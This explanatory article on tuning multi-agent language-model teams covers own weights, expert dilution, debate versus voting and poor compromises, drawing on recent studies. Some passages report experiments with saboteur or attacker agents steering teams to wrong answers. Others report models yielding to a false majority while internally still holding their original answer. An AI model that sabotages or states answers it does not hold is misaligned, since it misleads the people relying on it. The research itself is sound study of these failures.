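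The two errors largely cancel when the model can still see its first answer. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63 per cent. If the average figures applied exactly, a model that couldn't see its first answer would fall to about 37 per cent and switch answers, while one that could see it would fall to about 67 per cent.

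No single own weight describes this behaviour. When its answer was hidden, the model nearly always switched below a threshold of confidence and rarely switched above it. That threshold was 92 per cent for an adviser described as 60 per cent accurate, and 77 per cent even for one described as no better than chance. An averaging rule would have produced smaller movements in every case. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept to their answers when these were visible, but all three models are now old.

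More recent work suggests that the text in the prompt protects a model's answer, regardless of who wrote it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tried to talk Qwen3.5-27B out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A wrong claim from another participant did much less damage when the prompt first replayed the model's worked answer, whether it presented that answer as the model's own or as someone else's. The replay also made mistakes harder to correct. A bare note giving the right answer corrected 80 per cent of the model's wrong answers without the replay and 23 per cent with it.

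A builder can raise an agent's effective own weight by leaving its earlier reasoning in the prompt, or lower it by removing that reasoning, but cannot set it precisely this way. The layout of the prompt also affects the result. On questions that the model otherwise almost never missed, an unsupported wrong claim caused errors 22 per cent of the time when it came just before the answer and 11 per cent when it came in the system message. A wrong claim with a persuasive argument caused the most errors, 67 per cent, when it came before the question. A fitted own weight therefore applies only to the prompt layout that produced it.

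Models also differ in how easily they abandon correct answers. Ni cites Kumar and Chopra's finding that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and fewer than 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### Setting a belief without setting its weight

A prompt that gives an agent a belief may not control how firmly the agent holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* on nine open-weight models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a biased coin, either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the counts. They then showed it 16 new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved.

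If a model has already seen 64 tosses and then sees another 16, the old evidence should get 64/80 of the weight, an own weight of 0.8. Li and colleagues report how many new tosses the old belief was worth in practice, and their figures can be converted into own weights in the same way.

| Form of the evidence | Tosses that 64 were worth | Own weight against 16 new tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of outcomes | 20 to 53 | 0.56 to 0.77 |
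| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| Either form, after the model wrote out the counts | 58 to 67 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The largest models came no closer to 0.8 than the smallest. Reasoning helped when it put the counts into the text before the model answered. Li and colleagues conclude that these models work out the strength of a belief again each time from what they can read, rather than storing it with the belief. Condensing an agent's history into a summary between rounds, whether by code or another model, may therefore change the agent's own weight without changing its stated view.

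The wording of the question can also change the weight. In one case, a model had been told the coin's rate of heads. When asked one question, it didn't change its estimate no matter how much new evidence it saw. When asked another with the same correct answer, it gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 tosses. A designer who logs beliefs with one question and makes decisions with another may be measuring the wrong weight.

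Coin tosses are very different from a discussion of goals, but they have a correct own weight to compare with, which most discussions lack. The result suggests that a prompt telling an agent to keep 80 per cent of its view could be improved by also asking it to write down its current figure, its teammates' average and the weighted sum before it states a new position. None of these experiments tests that on a team, and if the agent can write out the sum, code can compute it more reliably.

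### What a starting goal in a prompt can be relied on to do

A starting goal in a prompt reliably affects what an agent says first. In Yazici and colleagues' bitcoin discussions, the scores began with a standard deviation of about 0.4, as expected from an even mix of for, neutral and against, so the agents took up the positions their prompts assigned.

After that, whether the goal lasts depends on whether the model's training also favours it. If it does, the goal may last without any help, and testing only that goal will make the prompt look more effective than it is. If training works against the goal, neither a stated own weight nor regular reminders will reliably preserve it. Probine and colleagues' agents reread their assigned stance before every post, yet under the fitted weights their starting views account for at most 12 per cent of the final result.

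Telling an agent never to give way may work better than giving it a percentage, as it often did for the attackers in Abedini and colleagues' study, but it makes the agent immovable rather than giving it an own weight of 0.8.

Most of the evidence concerns opinions on public questions and answers to factual ones, and a model may respond differently to an instruction from the person it works for. Most of the models tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. None of these studies tested a flagship model released in the second half of that year. Ni used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the misleading arguments but did not test it.

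A designer can test a model by running the same discussion twice with opposite goals for one agent. Suppose agent 1's prompt tells it to want 80 per cent for testing in one run and 10 per cent in the other, while its teammates start from the same positions. If all the agents apply an own weight of 0.8 and an anchor weight of 0.2, agent 1's final views should differ by about 43 points between the runs. Plain averaging would leave a difference of 17.5 points, and a strong lean would leave almost none. If the difference is much smaller than intended, the designer should store the goal in code and use the prompt only to have the agent argue for it.

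## Telling a good agreement from a poor compromise

A team may agree on something bad even if every agent gives its own belief exactly the weight its designer intended. Raising or lowering all these weights together won't fix this, because it doesn't change the final value that linear averaging reaches.

Own weights affect the quality of the result only in some cases. They matter if the discussion stops early and one agent's view decides the result. For example, after three rounds, agent 1's belief is 44.1 if every own weight is 0.6 and 66 if every own weight is 0.9, although the team's mean is 40 in both cases. Own weights also matter if they differ between agents or if the agents have anchors. Higher own weights can help when new arguments or evidence arrive between rounds, because they delay agreement.

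A poor compromise is an agreed view that is worse, by a stated measure, than one the team had available before it talked. The measure has to be chosen with care, because averaging passes one obvious test automatically. For any influence shares π_i that lead to a consensus x̄, when the true value is y,

(x̄ − y)² = Σ_i π_i (x_i(0) − y)² − Σ_i π_i (x_i(0) − x̄)²

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for agents that give probabilities. For the budget team with equal shares and a true value of 35, the agents' average squared error is 675 and their average squared distance from the consensus is 650. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the consensus. Because the average squared distance can't be negative, the squared error of the consensus is never larger than the influence-weighted average of its members' squared errors.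 The consensus can still be much worse than the best member's estimate. If the true value were 30, agent 3 would be exactly right and the consensus would be 10 points off.

### When the team dilutes its expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language models with their best members. In each team, four agents answered alone, stated their answers, and then talked for four rounds in random order. The team's answer was decided by a majority vote of their final answers. The code did no averaging, so any averaging came from the agents' own behaviour.

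On five benchmarks, the researchers built each team from models of different strength and gave it 100 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote without talk | Team after talk | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | At least one member correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
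| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues' main finding is that teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent lower after discussion than the figures in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team's 28 is 41.1 per cent below 47.5. The paper's conclusion applies this range to teams that knew who the expert was, but the range comes from teams that did not know. Teams that knew fell short by 3.7 to 24.2 per cent.

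The last column is a very demanding standard because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68 per cent of the time, but the team couldn't use any set of weights to identify which one. The best single model is a fairer comparison. Teams that didn't know who the expert was came within 2 points of it on four benchmarks, which is well within the margin of error for 100 questions. On MATH-500, they were 10.5 points behind.

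Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but the researchers picked the expert for each question using the answer key, which a deployed team would not have. They chose an agent that had answered correctly whenever there was one, so a team that copied the named agent would have matched the last column. On SimpleQA, the prompt told the agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct, and the team still got a few of those questions wrong.

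Three ranking tasks isolate the cause better, because the researchers decided which agent had the expert information. These teams used two older and cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. The error was the total number of places by which the items were out of position. The expert alone had an average error of 14.8, while a team that knew who the expert was had an error of 25.4. When all four agents had the expert information, the team's error was only 16.2, so discussion itself did little harm, and most of the loss came from mixing the expert's view with less informed ones.

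Naming the expert helped surprisingly little. When one agent had all the expert information, the team's error exceeded the expert's by the following percentages.

| Task | Expert not named | Expert named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival on the Moon | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

An automatic search for better prompts cut the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own error of 13.6. The improved prompt instructed the agents to copy the expert's ranking unless they had an exceptionally strong reason not to. A designer who is that sure of the expert can use the expert's ranking without a team discussion.

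### Whether the expert should hold firm

Pappu and colleagues also examined what the agents said in about 30 conversations per ranking task. Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled each turn, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94 per cent of its labels. The next table gives the correlation between how often a behaviour occurred and how far the team fell short of its expert. A positive number means teams did worse when the behaviour was more common.

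| Behaviour | Moon | Sea | Student president |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other agents propose a middle position | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Other agents defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| The expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| The expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

None of the correlations for the sea task is statistically significant. On the other two tasks, compromise was correlated with worse results and deference with better ones. The last row is the closest match to an expert giving its own belief a high weight, but it has the weakest evidence, since its correlation is significant only for the student president task and changes sign on the sea task.

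One likely reason is that an expert who holds firm doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. In one Moon conversation, the expert explained why a portable heater should not be ranked higher, and a teammate replied by proposing eighth place as a compromise. An expert who fails to persuade any of its three teammates has only one vote in four under a majority vote. Holding firm would have more effect under repeated averaging, because the teammates would keep moving towards the expert's view.

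The correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. A team that starts further from the expert's ranking has more to disagree about, so it may both make more compromises and end up with a larger error.

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Equal averaging would produce the same pattern, because it would dilute the expert's share of influence from 50 per cent in a team of two to 25 per cent in a team of four and 12.5 per cent in a team of eight. If the other agents each give their own belief a weight of 0.6, and every agent splits its remaining weight equally among its peers, an expert must give its own belief a weight of 0.867 to hold half of the influence in a team of four, and 0.943 in a team of eight.

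To check for dilution, a designer needs a set of questions with known answers and a record of each agent's answers before the discussion. The designer should pick the best agent using half of the questions and compare it with the team on the other half. Using the same questions for both steps would overstate the best agent's ability, because a top score is partly luck. If the team does worse than that agent, the designer can raise the agent's influence share or let it answer alone.

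### The protection that dilution gives

The same tendency to compromise may protect a team from a saboteur. In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking for the Moon and sea tasks and told it to make the team perform badly. The team's error rose very little. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, and none of the other agents had expert information that a compromise could have diluted.

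The attackers in Abedini and colleagues' study did more damage, turning correct answers into wrong ones a third of the time in fully connected teams. The two results may still be compatible. An attacker who defends one plausible wrong option is probably harder to spot than one who reverses a whole ranking, and a team's combined ranking can stay much the same when one member changes its own.

Giving an expert more influence weakens this protection. If agent 1 has 57 per cent of the influence, a 20-point error in its starting belief moves the consensus by 11.4 points, compared with 5 points if all the agents have equal influence.

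### When the best member changes from question to question

A fixed own weight assumes that the same agent is best throughout. Bause and colleagues argue that a team of language models can do better because each agent's influence varies with the question. They model the discussion with Friedkin and Johnsen's rule but let its weights depend on what is being asked. They prove that the team then beats its best single member if

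specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

The specialisation gain is how much error the team would avoid by following the best agent for each question instead of the best agent overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different views, as in the identity above. Routing regret is the error added by giving influence to agents that aren't the best for the question.

Suppose agents 1 and 4 estimate the cost of software and hardware projects, which are equally common. Agent 1's error variance is 1 on software and 9 on hardware, agent 4's is 9 on software and 1 on hardware, and their errors are independent. Each agent alone has an average error variance of 5.

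| Influence shares | Average variance |
| --- | --- |
| 80% to the right agent for each project | 1.0 |
| 50% each | 2.5 |
| 80% to agent 1 every time | 3.4 |
| 80% to the wrong agent for each project | 5.8 |

In the last row, the specialisation gain is 4, diversity adds 1.6 and the routing regret is 6.4, so the team does worse than either agent alone. Equal shares are a good choice if the designer can't tell which projects suit which agent.

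In Bause and colleagues' experiments, an agent's confidence relative to its teammates most influenced whose view prevailed, and teams often followed one or a few agents. Pappu and colleagues saw teams compromise instead, perhaps because an agent can move a heater to eighth place in a ranking but can't choose an answer halfway between B and C. Following the most confident agent helps only if confident agents are more often right, and Zhu and colleagues' measurements showed that a designer can't assume they are.

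### When the team settles too early

A team can agree before it has looked at enough alternatives, even if it has no expert whose view averaging would dilute. Averaging makes this worse if agents mainly investigate what they currently believe, because as their beliefs become more alike, they investigate more of the same things.

For example, suppose an automated test suite becomes worthwhile if testing gets between 65 and 75 per cent of the budget, and none of the four agents knows this. An agent has a one-in-five chance of finding out in each round that its belief is in that range. Only agent 1, which starts at 80, passes through the range.

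| Own weight for all agents | Rounds agent 1 spends in the range | Chance that it finds out | Rounds to agree within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 49% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 67% | 39 |

The high own weights help here because they keep agent 1's view different for longer, but they are an inefficient way to gain time. If agent 1 investigated the range five times on its own before the discussion, it would have the same 67 per cent chance, and the team could then agree in a single round of equal averaging.

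Language model agents also did better in experiments when they worked independently than when they talked for longer. When Kaesberg and colleagues required their agents to agree, they did so after an average of only 1.42 rounds. Having every agent draft its own answer before contact with the others improved results by up to 3.3 per cent, and a method that limited communication between agents improved them by up to 7.4 per cent. Adding rounds before a vote did not help, and on a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds rose from one to ten.

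The goal set in a prompt can also cause early agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, conclude that agents that aim for consensus filter out disagreements that carry useful information, while agents that compete to win a debate produce misleading messages. They propose asking agents to collaborate by giving informative and truthful messages, which did better than both on tasks such as finding errors.

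A designer can test whether a team settles too early by giving the same questions to two teams, one whose agents give their own beliefs a weight of 0.6 and one whose agents use 0.9. Averaging alone would bring both teams to the same answers, so a lasting difference in quality suggests that the agents learned something in the extra rounds the 0.9 team takes to agree. The designer should also check which way the answers moved, because bias from a model's training has more rounds to affect the slower team.

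### Early experiments with stubborn and agreeable agents

Two early studies of debate between language models seem to support opposite advice about how much weight an agent should give its own answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two prompts for copies of GPT-3.5. One asked each agent to update its answer based on the others' opinions, and the other asked it to use those opinions as additional advice. With the second prompt, the agents kept to their own answers more and took longer to agree, but their final answers were better. Du and colleagues show the improvement only in a graph, and neither prompt states a weight, so the result can't be converted into a recommended number.

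Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, instead told each agent to agree with the others a stated percentage of the time. They tested three debate methods, also with GPT-3.5, on 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Encouraging agreement improved a method called Multi-Persona by about 15 per cent and Du and colleagues' method by about 5 per cent, but hardly affected the third.

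The larger improvement was in Multi-Persona, which pairs an agent with a "devil" whose role is to contradict it, even when it is right. Without any instruction to agree, this made the final answers worse than the first agent's initial ones. Telling the devil to agree 90 per cent of the time removed most of that harm and took Multi-Persona from the worst of the methods tested to the best.

That explanation doesn't account for the gain from Du and colleagues' method, in which no agent had such a role. The type of question may be part of the explanation. On 50 arithmetic puzzles designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong, Multi-Persona did better with *less* agreement. Du and colleagues' tasks also included a lot of arithmetic and school mathematics, where an agent can check a solution step by step and has less reason to take a teammate's word for it.

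The best setting also varied by model. The level of agreement that suited GPT-3.5 worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B. All of these models are several generations old, so a designer can't reuse their settings but can still test several in the same way.

### Whether discussion beats a vote

Even a well-tuned discussion may add nothing to the agents' initial answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *Debate or Vote* by comparing several forms of debate with a majority vote taken before any discussion. They used five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks.

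| Model | One agent alone | Vote without talk | Best form of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Simple arithmetic problems account for much of the vote's lead over debate. With Qwen, the vote got 99 per cent of them right, and the best debate on average got 76 per cent. On the other six benchmarks together, that debate and the vote were practically equal, at 73.4 and 73.2 per cent. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.3 points without the arithmetic problems. When every Qwen agent heard every other, accuracy fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds of debate to 70.5 after five.

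Du and colleagues found the reverse for arithmetic. Three agents scored 82 per cent when they debated and 69 per cent when they voted, so the result depends on the model and the prompts.

On all five benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues' teams scored higher after discussion than by voting beforehand. On Humanity's Last Exam, their score rose from 14 to 28 per cent. Their teams combined strong and weak models, so three weak agents could outvote a strong one, but discussion gave the strong one a chance to persuade them. Copies of one model have less information to exchange. A designer should therefore expect more from discussion when the members differ in ability, although such a team also risks diluting its expert's view.

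Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which any agent that gave the correct answer had to keep it for the remaining rounds, while the others could still change theirs. This in effect raised the correct agent's weight on its own belief to one. Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent. The method needs an answer key, so it shows only what agents could achieve if they knew when to hold to their own answers. In a version that needs no answer key, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. That brought accuracy to about 76 per cent, still slightly below the vote taken without debate.

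Builders can't assume that the usual design, a fully connected team with a final vote, has already passed these comparisons. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that the field settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing the alternatives.

To see how a discussion affects an agent's answers, a designer should count how many it corrects and how many it makes wrong. If an agent is right on 70 of 100 questions before the discussion and 72 after, it may have corrected 4 answers and lost 2 correct ones, or corrected 20 and lost 18. The agent would gain far more from holding on to its correct answers in the second case.

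### When agents agree only in what they say

Some answers are spoiled because agents give in to a majority without being persuaded. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a test for this based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32 per cent of the time. The model receives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from seven other participants, then answers the question itself. A designer can run this test on questions that the model gets right alone. An agent that often gives in will not protect a correct minority view, whatever weight its prompt assigns to its own belief.

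*Silent Dissent* (2026) found that after agents gave in to a majority, their internal activations still represented the premise behind their original answer. This held for all four models in a version of the experiment that hid or removed the agent's earlier answer. With that answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. This is in line with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models keep an answer more often when they can see it.

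If agents state the majority's answer while still internally representing a different one, a final vote overstates how much the team really agrees. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that debate can expose errors or suppress correct minorities, and that existing methods can't distinguish between the two. A partial check is to show each agent the arguments in a fresh call, without saying how many teammates support each answer, and compare its reply with what it said in the discussion. If the replies often differ, the agents were probably swayed partly by the number of teammates behind an answer rather than by the arguments alone.

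### When the midpoint suits nobody

Agents with different goals can reach a poor compromise even if nobody makes a factual mistake. Averaging assumes that a position between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. This is reasonable for many budgets, but not for plans that work only as a whole.

Suppose the team can protect users from defects in two ways. It can use an automated test suite, which needs at least 70 per cent of the budget. Or it can release the product to a few users at a time and watch for problems, which works only if testing takes no more than 20 per cent, so that enough money is left for monitoring. Agent 1's proposal of 80 and agent 4's proposal of 10 are both sound. Agents 2 and 3 suggested 40 and 30 before anyone had worked out what those amounts would buy. The team's average of 40 is too little for the test suite and leaves too little for monitoring.

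Changing the weight agents give their own beliefs rarely helps. If the others use an own weight of 0.6, agent 1 needs about 0.97 to bring the consensus up to 70, and agent 4 needs about 0.96 to bring it down to 20. Anchors don't solve the problem either. With anchor weights of 0.2 and own weights of 0.8, agent 1 settles at 59.4 and agent 4 at 25.5, so even the two agents that started with workable plans no longer have one. Letting any one agent decide at that point would still produce a plan that fails.

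The team has to choose between whole plans instead. Suppose each agent rates every plan from zero to ten, where zero means the agent would be no better off than if the team failed to agree.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite, 80 per cent | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.75 | 648 |
| Gradual release, 10 per cent | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.75 | 900 |
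| Averaged budget, 40 per cent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

Every agent prefers both sound plans to the averaged budget, so averaging the figures makes the whole team worse off. Averaging the *ratings* avoids this, although here it leaves the two sound plans tied.

A majority vote chooses the test suite by three to one. The vote ignores how much each agent prefers one plan to another, so agent 4 gets a plan it rates at only 2, while agents 2 and 3 each gain only one point over the alternative. A standard bargaining rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together the agents' gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the highest product. This rule chooses the gradual release because no agent does badly under that plan.

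The bargaining rule multiplies ratings in the same way that an equally weighted logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, so in both, one agent can swing the result by exaggerating. If agent 1 claimed to rate the gradual release at 1 instead of 4, its product would drop to 225 and the test suite would win. Voting between two options is harder to exploit because exaggerating doesn't give an agent a second vote. If the agents can't be trusted to rate plans honestly and the same agent would keep losing the vote, the team can toss a coin between the sound plans or alternate them over several projects. With a coin toss, the agents' expected ratings are 6.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.5, all far above their ratings for the averaged budget.

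A team can test for a bad midpoint by having the agents rate it and the starting proposals as plans before they start averaging. One call per agent can cover all three options, so the budget team needs four calls, compared with 36 for nine rounds of discussion. If every agent rates the same starting proposal above the midpoint, the team shouldn't average the figures.

### A short audit

A designer can check for all of these problems using a log of the starting beliefs, the final result and, for goals, each agent's ratings.

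| Compare the result with | Warning sign | Likely problem | What to try first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best member, chosen on earlier questions | The result is less accurate | A diluted expert | Give that member more influence or let it decide |
| A vote or average taken before the talk | The result is no more accurate | Early settling, or a discussion with nothing to add | More independent work, or no discussion |
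| The range of starting beliefs | The result lies outside it and no new evidence explains why | A trained-in lean, or agents that count agreement as evidence | Have code do the averaging |
| The starting proposals, as every agent rates them | All agents prefer one of the proposals | A bad midpoint | Vote or bargain over whole plans |

The first two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In Choi and colleagues' study, debating Qwen agents did better than a single agent but worse than a vote. In Pappu and colleagues' study, the team working on MATH-500 did slightly better than a vote but much worse than its best member. Either team could look successful in a report that included only the favorable comparison.

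A team's result can be correct even when it falls outside the range of its members' starting views. Du and colleagues describe debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the team still reached the right one. Two agents that are each 90 per cent confident based on separate evidence should also end above 90. The designer should look for the argument or document that changed the team's view, and be suspicious of the result if there isn't one.

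Small audits can easily mislead. The strength of the evidence depends on how many questions the two methods judge differently, not on the total number of questions. If the discussion is right and the earlier vote wrong on 7 questions, and the reverse is true on 3, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.
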